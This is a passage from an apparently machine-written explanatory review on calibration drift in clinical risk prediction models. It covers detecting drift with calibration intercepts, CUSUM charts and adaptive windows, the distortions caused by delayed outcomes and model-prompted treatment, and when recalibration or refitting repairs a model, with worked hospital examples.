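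The absence of harm is easier to believe at hospital H, where alert rates and calibration were mostly stable. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* reports another mild case. Its cardiovascular model began to overpredict at later prediction dates, in line with falling rates of cardiovascular disease in British primary care, but the paper describes the error as not large.

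### Net benefit while staff act on the model

Net benefit measured in a hospital that already uses the model can be wrong, because treatment that prevents an injury makes a true positive look like a false positive. In the earlier ward example, staff treated the 200 patients with a predicted risk of 15% or more, and the treatment cut injuries among them from 40 to 20.

At a 15% threshold, each unnecessary treatment counts as 0.176 of an injury. Before staff used the model, its net benefit was (40 − 160 × 0.176)/1,000, or about +0.012. Afterwards it appears to be (20 − 180 × 0.176)/1,000, or about −0.012, which is worse than treating no one, even though the model prevented 20 injuries. Hoessly's condition also fails because only 10% of flagged patients now have an injury. A negative net benefit in live data is therefore ambiguous until the hospital knows which flagged patients received treatment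 and how much the treatment lowered their risk.

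## How can drift be detected while a model is in use?

A hospital can detect calibration drift by regularly comparing its patients' outcomes with the model's predictions. The main difficulties are collecting enough events, waiting for outcomes, and accounting for treatment that the model prompted.

### Signals that miss drift

A dashboard that shows only the c-statistic can miss calibration drift. In *Beyond P-Values*, Chakraborty (2026) simulated a model over 12 months as the outcome's frequency gradually changed. The c-statistic stayed near 0.83, but the calibration error rose from 0.02 to 0.12 after the fourth month. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* simulated a model that was left unchanged. Its c-statistic was 0.81 in the final period and its calibration slope stayed within 0.02 of 1, but its calibration intercept moved further from zero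 at each check.

*Evaluation of a five-year predicted survival model for cystic fibrosis* found the same pattern in real patients. The c-statistic ranged from 0.87 to 0.91 in registry cohorts from 1993 to 2016, and the calibration slopes were close to 1. The calibration intercept was 0.05 in the original validation cohort of 1993 to 1997 and 0.74 in patients from 1999 to 2004, so the model predicted too few deaths. Not all of this increase was drift, because a newly assembled cohort from 1993 to 1997 already had an intercept of 0.33. The study attributes the growing error to having excluded patients who had transplants.

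The number of alerts is a poor guide too, because it depends only on the predictions. In the kidney example, the number of patients at or above the 10% cutoff fell only from 5,500 to 5,000 while injuries halved. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* reports that a widely used sepsis model produced more alerts early in the Covid-19 pandemic. A hospital could not have told from the count alone whether its patients were sicker or the model was wrong.

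Kopanitsa recommends tracking the calibration slope or intercept over recent patients. Calibration-in-the-large (a) is the better first choice because it needs the least data and responds to the most common kind of drift. A hospital that uses a risk threshold to make decisions should also compare predicted and observed risk among patients near that threshold.

### How many events a check needs

The standard error of a, which measures how much the estimate varies by chance, is approximately:

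SE(a) ≈ 1/√(Σ p̂(1−p̂))

The sum runs over all patients in the check. If the predictions are right, it is the variance of the number of events, so the event count typically differs from its expected value by the square root of the sum. A small increase in a raises the expected count by about the sum times that increase. Dividing the typical difference by the sum gives the formula.

To detect a shift with 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the shift has to be about 2.8 standard errors. The sum must therefore be at least 7.85 divided by the square of the shift. If everyone's risk is close to 5%, each event adds about 0.95 to the sum, which gives these sample sizes:

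| Shift in a | Change in patients' odds | Events needed | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 10% lower | 830 | 16,500 |
| −0.2 | 18% lower | 210 | 4,100 |
| −0.3 | 26% lower | 90 | 1,800 |
| −0.5 | 39% lower | 33 | 660 |

Detecting a shift takes somewhat more events when predictions are spread out. In year 0 of the kidney example, each event adds only 0.73 to the sum, so detecting a shift of 0.2 takes about 270 events. The formula also underestimates the standard error once a model has drifted far. For the kidney model in year 5, it gives 0.039, while using the corrected risks gives 0.049.

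An older rule of thumb is to have at least 100 events and 100 non-events, or 200 of each. Binuya, Engelhardt and colleagues (2022) report in *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models* that the rule is meant to give 80% power to detect a departure from values such as an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. Near a 5% event rate, 100 events can detect a shift in the intercept a of about 0.29, and 200 events a shift of about 0.20. These numbers of events are therefore reasonable for detecting moderate drift but too few for slow drift. Binuya and colleagues note that newer methods aim for a precise estimate instead of a given power. With 200 events, the 95% interval for a is about ±0.14.

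These figures treat the model's starting point as known. To show that *a* has changed by 0.2 between two periods of equal size, a hospital needs about 410 events in each.

Small hospitals will often miss real drift. A hospital with 1,000 heart operations a year and 3% mortality has about 30 deaths, so one year's data can reliably reveal only a shift of about 0.5 or more. At the rate the original EuroSCORE drifted, a shift that large takes about seven years. A national registry with 30,000 operations could detect a shift of about 0.1 in a single year. Pooling data across hospitals therefore helps, but it can hide a local problem, such as a change in one hospital's records.

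Pooling patients has the same drawback, because errors in different groups can cancel out. *Emerging algorithmic bias* monitored its surgical models across the whole population, as hospitals usually do. Checking each group separately requires 200 events in each group.

### Scheduled checks and rolling windows

The simplest method is a yearly check that raises an alarm when the 95% interval for a excludes 0. A sudden change can go unnoticed for up to a year, and for six months on average. Each check on a perfectly calibrated model has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one over ten years is about 40%. A tolerance set in advance, such as acting only when a is beyond ±0.2, prevents alarms about errors too small to matter.

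A rolling window shortens the delay by repeating the check on the most recent patients, for example every month. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patients a year, all with a predicted risk of 5%, and each check covers the latest 4,000. If the odds of the outcome suddenly fall by 18%, the window at first contains mostly patients from before the change, and the calibration intercept *a* crosses the alarm limit only after about 2,900 new patients, or three and a half months. If the odds halve, it takes about 1,000 new patients.

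A smaller window reacts sooner to a large change but has less power to detect a small one. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* used a window of 2,000 patients for a Covid-19 model to balance speed against power. With monthly checks, the result can also cross the limit by chance at any of twelve checks a year, though the checks are not fully independent when their windows overlap.

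*Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* (2026) proposes calculating the expected calibration error over a rolling window and acting when it stays above a preset tolerance. Requiring a sustained rise should reduce false alarms but delay detection. Small samples inflate the expected calibration error, so the baseline should come from a window of the same size.

### Control charts

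A control chart accumulates evidence of drift patient by patient. The best-known type for small, persistent changes is the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025) adapted it to calibration in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift*. Their version needs only the predictions and outcomes, so it works for any kind of model.

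The user first chooses a miscalibration worth detecting, such as halved odds. For each patient, the chart calculates W, the logarithm of how much likelier the outcome is under that miscalibration than under the model's own prediction. It then updates a running total S:

S(new) = max(0, S(old) + W)

For a patient with a predicted risk of 5%, halving the odds gives a risk of 2.6%. The total rises by ln(0.974/0.95), or 0.025, if the patient has no event and falls by 0.67 if the patient has one. When the model is right, about one such patient in 20 has an event, so the falls outweigh the rises and the total keeps returning to zero. When the odds have halved, only about one in 39 has an event, so the total climbs until it crosses the alarm limit.

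At each time point, Franck and colleagues simulated thousands of sets of outcomes from the model's predictions and set the chart's limit so that a calibrated model had a fixed chance of crossing it. They ran separate charts for predictions that were too high, too low, too extreme and too close together.

Franck and colleagues set the chance of a false alarm at 1 in 200 per time point. With calibrated predictions, a false alarm came after 205 to 234 time points on average, close to the intended 200. When the researchers doubled or halved the odds, with one prediction per time point, the alarm came after 37 or 38 predictions on average, though one run in ten took more than 76.

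Delays in a hospital would probably be longer, because the simulated predictions were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and outcomes at such risks provide much more information than outcomes at a risk of 5%. A false-alarm rate of 1 in 200 patients would also mean 50 false alarms a year in a hospital that sees 10,000 patients a year.

If that hospital accepts one false alarm in ten years and every prediction is 5%, a control chart designed to detect a halving of the odds needs about 770 patients to do so. That is four weeks of admissions and about 20 events. By standard approximations, the same chart would need several thousand patients to detect an 18% fall in the odds. A chart designed for that smaller fall would need about 4,200, roughly as many as a single planned check. Control charts therefore save the most time when the change is large.

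Surgeons have used a similar chart since 2000, when Steiner and colleagues published one that tracks surgical results and adjusts for each patient's risk. As with comparisons of O:E ratios, an alarm can mean that the surgery has changed or that the chart's risk model is out of date.

### Dynamic calibration curves and adaptive windows

*Detection of calibration drift in clinical prediction models to inform model updating* (Davis and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that doesn't require choosing a window length. The system grew out of *Stabilizing Calibration of Clinical Prediction Models in Non-Stationary Environments* (Davis, 2019) and has two parts.

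The first part is a calibration curve. After each new outcome, an algorithm called online stochastic gradient descent moves the curve a small step towards that outcome, so recent patients gradually outweigh older ones. The gap between the curve and the diagonal estimates the current miscalibration.

The second part monitors the miscalibration with an adaptive window. *One or two things we know about concept drift* describes ADWIN, the most popular algorithm of this type. It stores recent values, splits them into an older and a newer part at every possible point, and compares the two averages for each split. If the largest difference is too big to be chance, it raises an alarm, dates the change to that split, and drops the older values. While nothing changes, the window grows, which makes slow drift easier to detect.

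The system detected drift accurately in simulations and case studies. With each alarm, it also identified a window of recent patients for updating the model, and in simulations most of those patients had arrived after the drift began. A yearly check or a CUSUM alarm does not directly identify such a window. As with any window-based method, the detection delay depends on the size of the change and the number of events. A sensitivity setting determines how often chance variation triggers an alarm.

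Franck and colleagues seem mistaken in describing this system as limited to logistic regression. Davis and colleagues designed it for models built with many kinds of learning algorithm, and a calibration curve needs only predictions and outcomes.

### A comparison on real records

*Temporal Drift in Action* (2026) compared several triggers for recalibrating a model, using the same records from the Connected Bradford database. The model resembled QRISK2 and predicted the ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke. The team checked it monthly from 2008 to 2015 and recalibrated it whenever a measure crossed a preset limit.

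Recalibrating when performance crossed a set limit gave the most accurate and stable predictions, and recalibrating in response to differences between predictions and outcomes did about as well. Recalibrating at fixed intervals gave reasonably accurate predictions and made the workload predictable. QRISK is updated on a fixed yearly schedule, according to *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*.

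The two best kinds of trigger would be hard to use in practice because they need ten-year outcomes, and a patient scored in June 2010 has a complete one only in June 2020. The paper suggests that triggers that do not need long-term outcomes may be more practical when the delay is long, though they were not the most accurate.

### Outcomes that arrive late

The delay before an alarm is the time it takes to collect enough events plus the time before each outcome is known, which is a few days for kidney injury in hospital and a month for 30-day mortality.

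Counting patients too early can create false drift. Suppose a hospital checks a model of 30-day mortality on its last three months of admissions, 2,500 patients with 125 expected deaths. Patients admitted in the last month have not completed their 30 days, and about half of their 42 expected deaths are still to come. If the hospital counts everyone still alive as a survivor, it finds about 104 deaths, an O:E ratio of 0.83, and a perfectly calibrated model appears to have shifted by about −0.19. Including only patients whose outcome is already known makes mortality look too high instead, because it adds the last month's early deaths but none of its survivors. The safest rule is to include only patients admitted at least 30 days ago.

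Kopanitsa argues that hospitals can still check calibration using partial or delayed outcomes and proxy events if they plan for them. A ten-year model that also predicts risk at one or two years can be checked at those points. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* compares predicted and observed risk in 25 risk groups, using Kaplan–Meier estimates to account for patients with incomplete follow-up. But a model that is accurate for the first two years can still be wrong about the next eight, for example if a new drug takes years to show its benefit.

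### Signals that need no outcomes

A model's inputs and predictions are available immediately. Guan and colleagues distinguish monitoring that uses outcomes from monitoring that only compares the distribution of inputs or predictions with that of an earlier period. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) proposes separate formal tests for changes in patient characteristics and for worse performance.

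Input checks are good at finding broken data feeds, changes in a laboratory's units and rises in missing values, and can do so within days. Kopanitsa found that a rise in missing values went along with worse calibration. But input checks cannot establish that calibration has changed, because a model that was right for every kind of patient stays calibrated when only the mix of patients changes. With enough data, tests also detect trivial differences. For example, with 50,000 patients in each period and a standard deviation of 15 years, a difference of 0.2 years in mean age is statistically significant.

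Calibration can also change while the inputs stay the same. In the heart surgery series, monitoring only the predictions for patients aged 80 or over would have shown almost no change while their mortality halved.

Predictions can be used to estimate a new event rate, assuming that patient characteristics have not changed among patients with the event or among those without it. In year 0, the kidney model flagged 91% of patients with an injury and 51% of those without. If those shares hold, the event rate equals the flagged share minus 0.51, divided by 0.40. If the event rate halves and nothing else changes, the model flags 53% of patients and the formula correctly gives 5%. In the original year 5, however, the model flagged 50%, and the formula gives an impossible −2.5%. The assumption had failed, and in less extreme cases the wrong estimate would look plausible.

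*Managing Data Shifts in Clinical AI* reports that updating models when incoming data shifted worked better than leaving them unchanged, especially during the pandemic. This supports updating, but it does not show that the shifts were a sign of miscalibration. Shifts in incoming data are most useful as a reason to check predictions against outcomes sooner.

### Treatment that the model prompted

When treatment prevents an event, a correct prediction looks too high, as in the ward where staff halved the risk of every flagged patient. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, studied whether a hospital can avoid this error by monitoring only untreated patients.

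Calibration can be checked in untreated patients alone, because it compares patients with the same prediction. Suppose 200 patients have a predicted risk of 20% and doctors treat half of them. If doctors choose whom to treat using only the prediction, about 20 of the 100 untreated patients will have an injury when the model is right. The c-statistic cannot be checked this way, because the untreated patients are mostly those at low risk.

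If doctors treat the patients who look sickest, perhaps only 12% of the untreated patients will have an injury, and a model that correctly predicts a 20% risk will seem to overpredict. Feng and colleagues show that monitoring is still valid if this selection effect stays constant. When the true risk falls from 20% to 16%, the risk among untreated patients falls from 12% to 8%, so the drop of 4 percentage points is still visible. In that case, monitoring can detect drift from the starting point, but it cannot show whether the model was calibrated to begin with.

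Feng and colleagues developed a CUSUM that estimates the starting point from an initial group of patients. They set the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period at 10%. In simulations, the actual rate was above 10% when the initial group was small and approached 10% as the group grew.

One monitoring chart was tested on records of 2,434 patients, using a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. Monitoring began in December 2019, with the false-alarm chance set at 20%. The chart began to climb in May 2020 and raised an alarm late that year. By the time of the alarm, the department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, the pandemic had changed which patients had surgery, and the virus had affected patients' health. The chart could not identify which of these changes was responsible, which matters for deciding how to respond.

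Drift is harder to detect when doctors rely heavily on a model. Feng and colleagues simulated doctors who treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%. When the change in risk was concentrated in high-risk patients, detection took much longer, because few of those patients were left untreated. The delay also grew when doctors changed how they chose patients for treatment. If this change happened at the same time as the drift, the monitoring chart's power to detect the drift fell by 30%.

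One proposed remedy is to randomly select some patients for whom doctors receive no recommendation, where this is ethical. Their outcomes show what happens without the model's influence, though doctors may still treat some of them. A hospital would need roughly 100 to 150 such patients to detect a halving of the odds among patients at 20% risk, and more than 1,200 to detect a shift of 0.2 in the log odds. If the treatment halves the risk and none of these patients receives it, about 10 in every 100 will have an injury that the model could have helped to prevent.

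## When does recalibration repair a drifted model, and when does it mislead?

When a model's probabilities have drifted, a hospital can change one number in the model, rebuild it completely, or do something in between. Recalibration, the lightest update, works well when the error is about the same for every patient and is likely to last. It can mislead when the error differs between groups of patients or has a temporary cause. It can also cause harm when the predictions look too high only because staff acted on them.

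### The ladder of updates

| Update | What the hospital estimates from recent patients | Numbers estimated | Drift it can repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| New intercept | An amount to add to every patient's log-odds | 1 | Everyone's odds have changed by about the same factor |
| New intercept and slope | That amount and a multiplier for the log-odds | 2 | Also predictions that are too extreme or too close together |
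| Refitting | The constant and every coefficient | One per coefficient, plus one | Also changes in the effects of single predictors |
| Continuous updating | The same as refitting, but after every new patient, with older patients counting less | As for refitting | The same changes while they are still under way |

To update only the intercept, an analyst runs the fixed-slope regression on recent patients and adds the resulting a to the model's constant. In year 5 of the kidney example, adding −0.75 lowers the expected number of injuries from 900 to 500, the number that occurred. To update both the intercept and the slope, the analyst runs the free-slope regression and replaces each prediction p̂ with expit(α + b·logit(p̂)). Both corrections use only predictions and outcomes, so they work for a random forest as well as for a logistic regression.

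Neither correction changes the ranking of patients or the c-statistic if b is above 0, because the corrected risk then rises with p̂. A negative b would reverse the ranking and would mean that patients with higher predictions had lower risks. Such a model is not worth recalibrating.

Recalibration preserves the ranking of patients' risks only in models with a yes-or-no outcome. Van Calster, Van Hoorde and colleagues (2017), in *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression*, studied a model that classifies pregnancies of unknown location as failed, normally placed or ectopic (outside the womb). They found that recalibrating it can change the ranking. Suppose the odds of failed, normal and ectopic pregnancy are 1 : 8 : 1 for one woman and 8 : 1 : 1.2 for another, so their ectopic risks are 10% and 12%. If a correction doubles the odds of a failed pregnancy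 for both, their ectopic risks become 9% and 7%, and the order reverses.

The earlier invented model with two risk factors shows the limits of recalibration. In that model, the true effect of factor B had weakened. The refitted column assumes unlimited data.

| Risk factors present | Share of patients | Actual risk | Frozen model | New intercept | New intercept and slope | Refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
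| Neither | 49% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 3.0% | 4.9% | 4.7% |
| A only | 21% | 18% | 18% | 12% | 12% | 18% |
| B only | 21% | 7.6% | 18% | 12% | 12% | 7.6% |
| Both | 9% | 27% | 50% | 39% | 28% | 27% |
| c-statistic | | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

The new intercept corrects the average prediction by lowering everyone's, including the predictions for the 70% of patients for whom the frozen model was correct. On a ward that treats at a predicted risk of 15%, patients with only factor A would lose a treatment they should have. A new intercept and slope make the calibration curve almost perfect, but patients with only A still get the same prediction as patients with only B, and it is wrong for both. Only refitting the model gives the two groups different predictions.

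In *Recalibrating prognostic models to improve predictions of in‐hospital child mortality*, models for children in resource-limited settings stayed poorly calibrated after recalibration. The paper attributes this to predictors having different effects in different populations, but changing death rates may also have contributed. In the data used to develop one pneumonia model, 3.2% of children died, compared with 8.1% in the data used to update it and 9.6% in the data used to test it.

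### A suicide-attempt score frozen in 2015

The adolescent score built by Ma and colleagues suits the simplest update, because its ranking and slope hardly changed. The data come from the Youth Risk Behavior Survey, which questions a new national sample of American students in grades 9 to 12 every two years. Across five surveys, 68,682 students answered the question about suicide attempts, and 6,855 reported at least one in the previous 12 months. The score uses 14 answers on topics such as bullying, sadness, fights, drug use and sleep, and leaves out questions about suicidal thoughts or plans. The team fitted it to the 2015 survey and then left it unchanged.

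| Survey | Students reporting an attempt | c-statistic | Calibration intercept (95% interval) | Calibration slope | O:E ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 7.4% | 0.860 | −0.266 (−0.415 to −0.143) | 0.996 | 0.83 |
| 2019 | 8.9% | 0.856 | −0.115 (−0.221 to −0.015) | 0.993 | 0.92 |
| 2021 | 10.2% | 0.852 | 0.030 (−0.090 to 0.128) | 1.013 | 1.02 |
| 2023 | 9.5% | 0.860 | −0.148 (−0.285 to −0.019) | 1.009 | 0.90 |

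In 2015 the c-statistic was 0.859, and 8.6% of students reported an attempt. With slopes this close to 1, the two kinds of calibration intercept are practically equal. The error was largest after two years, had disappeared by 2021, and returned in 2023.

In 2019 and 2023, more students reported attempts than in 2015, but the score still predicted too many. Adjusting the score by the change in the attempt rate alone would have raised predictions that were already too high. Ma and colleagues explain this by splitting the change in the attempt rate since 2015 into two main parts. The first is the change in the frozen score's average prediction, which reflects students' answers to the 14 questions. The second is the difference between the frozen score and a new model fitted to the later survey, averaged over the same students, which reflects a change in risk among students who gave the same answers.

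| Survey | Change in attempt rate since 2015 (percentage points) | From students' answers | From risk given the same answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | −1.19 | +0.37 | −1.55 |
| 2019 | +0.34 | +1.10 | −0.75 |
| 2021 | +1.61 | +1.39 | +0.21 |
| 2023 | +0.90 | +1.92 | −1.01 |

Each row has a remainder of about 0.01 points. In three of the four surveys, the two parts had opposite signs. The students' answers implied more risk than in 2015, but students with the same answers were less likely to report an attempt. Ma and colleagues present this as a description, not as evidence of causes.

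#### The updating experiment

The team then tested how much new data each update needs. For each later survey, they drew 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 students with known outcomes, updated the score on them, and tested it on students from other sampling areas in the same survey. They repeated this 50 times, using the same students for every method.

With 250 students, refitting lowered the median c-statistic by 0.036 to 0.043 compared with the frozen score and also worsened the Brier score. The sample typically contained only 19 to 27 attempts. A new intercept beat refitting on both measures in all 50 repetitions for every survey. Shrinking the refitted coefficients more strongly did not solve the problem.

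The next table shows, for 1,000 students, how often each method brought the intercept within 0.10 of zero and the slope between 0.90 and 1.10. Ma and colleagues chose these limits in advance but did not derive them from clinical needs.

| Survey | New intercept | New intercept and slope | Refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 88% | 84% | 22% |
| 2019 | 80% | 76% | 54% |
| 2021 | 84% | 72% | 68% |
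| 2023 | 76% | 66% | 70% |

With 2,000 students, estimating a new intercept succeeded in 92% to 100% of repetitions. With 1,000 students, estimating a slope along with the intercept slightly lowered the success rate, because the slope was already right and estimating it only added noise. In 2021, the frozen score was already well calibrated, so updating it mainly made the results more variable.

A single team with one sample would probably have lower success rates than these. Each repetition combined predictions from five updates, each fitted to its own sample, so their errors partly cancelled. By the standard-error formula used earlier for planning checks, a new intercept estimated from one random sample of 1,000 students would fall within 0.10 of the right value only 55% to 60% of the time. The comparison between methods is more reliable than the success rates themselves.

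The experiment also updated and tested the score within the same survey, whereas a hospital uses an updated model on future patients. If the team had corrected the intercept after each survey and used the score in the next one, the first table shows that the intercept would have been 0.151 in 2019 instead of −0.115, 0.145 in 2021 instead of 0.030, and −0.178 in 2023 instead of −0.148. All three are further from zero than without the correction. The differences are small compared with the confidence intervals, but there is no sign that correcting the intercept every two years would have helped. Ma and colleagues found much the same when they refitted the score to each survey and applied it to the next. Only the model carried from 2017 to 2019 was closely calibrated.

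Students reported their own past suicide attempts, nobody checked the reports against medical records, and the questions about risk factors covered overlapping periods. The score therefore identifies students who report a past attempt and does not forecast future ones. The share of students who skipped the question about attempts fell from 20% in 2015 to 4% in 2023, and the overall response rate fell from 60% to 35%, so some of the apparent drift may come from changes in who answered.

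### How to choose between updates

In *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method*, Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues (2017) proposed a formal procedure for choosing how to update a model. It compares the refitted model with each simpler version in turn, using likelihood ratio tests, which measure how much better one model fits the data than another.

1. Compare the refitted model with the original. If it does not fit significantly better, keep the original.
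2. Otherwise, compare it with the model that has only a new intercept. If it does not fit significantly better, use the new intercept.
3. Otherwise, compare it with the model that has a new intercept and slope. If it does not fit significantly better, use that model, and if it does, refit.

The order of the tests keeps the chance of updating a correct model near 5%, although in simulations it was slightly higher with small samples.

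Their clearest example is a seven-predictor model for indolent prostate cancer, a slow-growing kind that may not need treatment. In the patients used to develop the model, 20% had indolent cancer, compared with 49% of 278 men whose cancer was found through screening. In the screened men, the intercept was 2.58 and the slope 1.01, so the predictions were far too low but their spread was about right. The refitted model fitted much better than the original (P < 0.001), but not significantly better than the model with a new intercept (P = 0.40), so the procedure chose the new intercept. Someone who made only the first comparison would have refitted the model, which would have left the c-statistic at 0.75 and lowered the slope in new patients to about 0.86 because of overfitting.

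A good intercept and slope do not always mean that the coefficients are still right. Another model, which predicts serious bacterial infection in children with fever, had an intercept of −0.18 and a slope of 0.96 in 2,019 later patients at the same hospital, yet the procedure selected refitting. Refitting raised the c-statistic only from 0.76 to 0.77. In smaller samples of the same children, the procedure usually selected the original model, so a result of no update can mean that there were too few patients to tell whether one was needed.

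Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, tested the procedure by applying it repeatedly. They built a model to predict death within a year of a lung transplant, using data on 2,853 American patients from 2007 to 2009, and updated it every quarter from 2010 to 2015. Each quarter had about 456 patients and 60 deaths, and refitting the model required estimating 15 parameters.

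| Update strategy | Data used for each quarterly update | c-statistic | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | – | 0.603 | 0.79 |
| New intercept | Latest quarter | 0.605 | 0.76 |
| New intercept and slope | Latest quarter | 0.601 | 0.77 |
| Closed testing | Latest quarter | 0.575 | 0.12 |
| Refitting | Latest quarter | 0.570 | 0.02 |
| New intercept and slope | Latest eight quarters | 0.607 | 0.92 |
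| Refitting | Latest eight quarters | 0.602 | 0.76 |

Refitting on one quarter's data left the model nearly useless, since a slope of 0.02 means that the differences between its predictions were nearly all noise. The closed testing procedure did little better. It chose refitting five times out of 12, although there were only about four deaths per estimated parameter. A significance test does not prevent overfitting when it uses so little data. With two years of data per update, refitting performed about as well as recalibration, but no better.

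Recalibration left the model's main weakness untouched, which was that it ranked patients poorly from the start.

### Frozen and continuously updated models

Continuous updating avoids the choice between old and new data by gradually giving earlier patients less weight. Jenkins, Martin and colleagues compared it with simpler methods in *Comparing Predictive Performance of Time Invariant and Time Variant Clinical Prediction Models*, using data on heart operations at one Manchester hospital. They fitted models to predict death in hospital on 3,021 operations from 2009 to 2011, using the EuroSCORE II predictors except two missing from the data, and tested them on 7,749 operations from 2012 to mid-2019.

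The team left one model unchanged and recalibrated another at the start of each year. The third model's intercept followed a straight-line trend estimated from the first three years and extended into the future. The fourth was a Bayesian model that updated all its coefficients after every operation. Each new operation reduced the weight of earlier ones by 0.03%, so an operation's weight halved after about 2,300 more, or a little over two years.

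The Bayesian model had the best c-statistic over the whole test period, 0.778 (95% interval 0.747 to 0.809), and its average predictions stayed close to the observed mortality every year. The yearly recalibrated model was about as well calibrated, and both were better calibrated than the frozen model. The model with the trend did worst, with a calibration-in-the-large of −0.688, which means the actual odds of death were about half of what it predicted. It probably extrapolated a rise in risk estimated from only three years of data.

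The Bayesian model's better ranking may have little to do with drift. The original data contained only 92 deaths, fewer than six per predictor, so the frozen model probably had imprecise coefficients from the start. The Bayesian model was continually updated with new deaths and would have improved even if nothing in the hospital had changed. A comparison that started with several thousand deaths would be a fairer test of whether continuous updating tracks real changes.

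The frozen model was miscalibrated in 2014, when fewer patients died than it predicted, and the recalibrated model was miscalibrated in 2015. The yearly recalibration may have adjusted to an unusual 2014, but with about 43 deaths a year, this pattern could also be due to chance. Jenkins and colleagues conclude that Bayesian updating is preferable where a hospital has a continuous flow of data, and that recalibration is otherwise likely to be enough.

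*Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* reports simulations in which refitting worked better with data from both earlier and new patients than with data from new patients alone. In many cases there were too few new patients to fit a model. Bayesian updating suits that situation because it starts from the existing coefficients and adjusts them as new data arrive.

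### Recalibrating before the cause is known

Recalibration is easiest to justify when the reason for the error is known. *Prospective validation of an electronic health record-based, real-time suicide risk model* describes 115,905 live predictions at a Tennessee medical centre, of which 129 were followed by a suicide attempt within 30 days. The developers had deliberately included many patients who had attempted suicide, 3,250 alongside 12,695 who had not, so that the model could learn from a rare event. The odds of an attempt were therefore about 230 times lower in live use than in the development data, and the team had expected miscalibration.

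In one study, researchers fitted a new intercept and slope to the first five months of predictions and applied them to the next five. A test of calibration gave P = 0.001 before the correction and P = 0.26 afterwards. With perhaps 60 or 70 attempts in the second period, the later result is only weak evidence that the probabilities were right. Staff did not see the predictions, so the model cannot have changed the outcomes. The study is good evidence that recalibration can correct for an artificial event rate.

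The cause of miscalibration is often unknown, and Swaminathan and colleagues argue that a team should then investigate before recalibrating. They call adjusting a model without asking why it is wrong "reflexive recalibration". In their example, researchers at Hospital A develop Model X to predict whether cancer will return after surgery. Hospital B finds the model miscalibrated and recalibrates it to produce Model X*. The miscalibration arose because pathologists at the two hospitals evaluate tumours differently. Hospital B cannot tell from the calibration plot alone which model is better.

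| Situation | Better choice |
|---|---|
| Hospital A's pathology is typical and B's is unusual | Model X in most populations |
| Hospital B's pathology is typical and A's is unusual | Model X* in most populations |
| Both approaches are common | X or X*, depending on each hospital's pathology |
| There is also a third common approach | X, X* or a third model, depending on the pathology |
| Hospital B is about to adopt A's approach | Model X, even at Hospital B |

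Swaminathan and colleagues add that other sites can use an explanation of why a model is miscalibrated, but not a local correction. For example, if a model underpredicts because clinics record family history selectively, every similar clinic can use that knowledge. About 5,000 American hospitals have an intensive care unit, many with fewer than five beds, and most could never collect enough events to recalibrate a sepsis model themselves.

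The opposing view is that patients need correct probabilities while the investigation goes on. Van Calster and colleagues (2019), whom Swaminathan and colleagues cite as an example of that view, advise considering an update whenever validation shows poor calibration. In year 5 of the kidney example, each month of delay, with the old model still used at its original cutoff, lost about 20 net true positives compared with using a corrected model. Swaminathan and colleagues do not reject recalibration itself, and they accept that a partial understanding of the cause can be enough to act on.

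Their example also supports prompt local correction more than they suggest. In the first situation in the table, which they count as one where using X* does outright harm, the patients harmed are at other hospitals that adopt X*. At Hospital B, where pathologists keep working as they did, X* gives better probabilities than X. The correction harms Hospital B's own patients only in the last situation, after its pathologists change their methods.

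Temporary causes of drift are therefore the main danger for a hospital that recalibrates its own model. In the two-factor model, when the software stopped recording factor B and treated it as absent, the calibration-in-the-large was +0.60. Suppose the hospital adds 0.60 to every log-odds, and a technician later repairs the data feed. The model would then overpredict for everyone. A patient with both factors would have a predicted risk of 65% and an actual risk of 50%. Repairing the feed first would have corrected the predictions without changing the model.

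A hospital can correct its predictions now and still look for the cause of the drift if it stores the frozen model's original output and applies the correction as a separate, dated step. It can then remove the correction when the cause disappears. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* repeats a related warning from the original TRIPOD reporting guideline against updating a model in new data before measuring how well the existing one performs there.

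### Recalibrating to treated patients

Treatment that the model prompted is the most dangerous cause of drift to overlook. In the earlier ward example, staff treated the 200 of 1,000 patients whose predicted risk was above the 15% threshold, which cut kidney injuries from 80 to 60. The next table shows what happens if the ward recalibrates the model on those results.

| Model | Prediction for the 800 | Prediction for the 200 | Are the 200 still treated? | Injuries afterwards |
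|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 5% | 20% | Yes | 60 |
| New intercept | 3.7% | 15.3% | Yes, barely | 60 |
| New intercept and slope | 5% | 10% | No | 80 |

Updating both the intercept and the slope matches the ward's data exactly but does the most damage. As with the refitted model described earlier, the predictions for the 200 treated patients fall below the 15% threshold, and they lose their treatment. Updating only the intercept keeps them just above 15%, and a ward with a 16% threshold would have stopped treating them too. It also makes the predictions for the 800 untreated patients too low, although nothing about them has changed.

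Liley and colleagues illustrate the same mistake with influenza vaccination. When nobody has had the vaccine, risk estimates justify vaccinating widely. Once many people are vaccinated, the risk looks much lower, and a model updated on data from those years could make vaccination seem unnecessary. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* notes a similar problem with the surgical score EuroSCORE II. A new version fitted to current patients would estimate their risk after doctors had already seen, and perhaps acted on, the old score.

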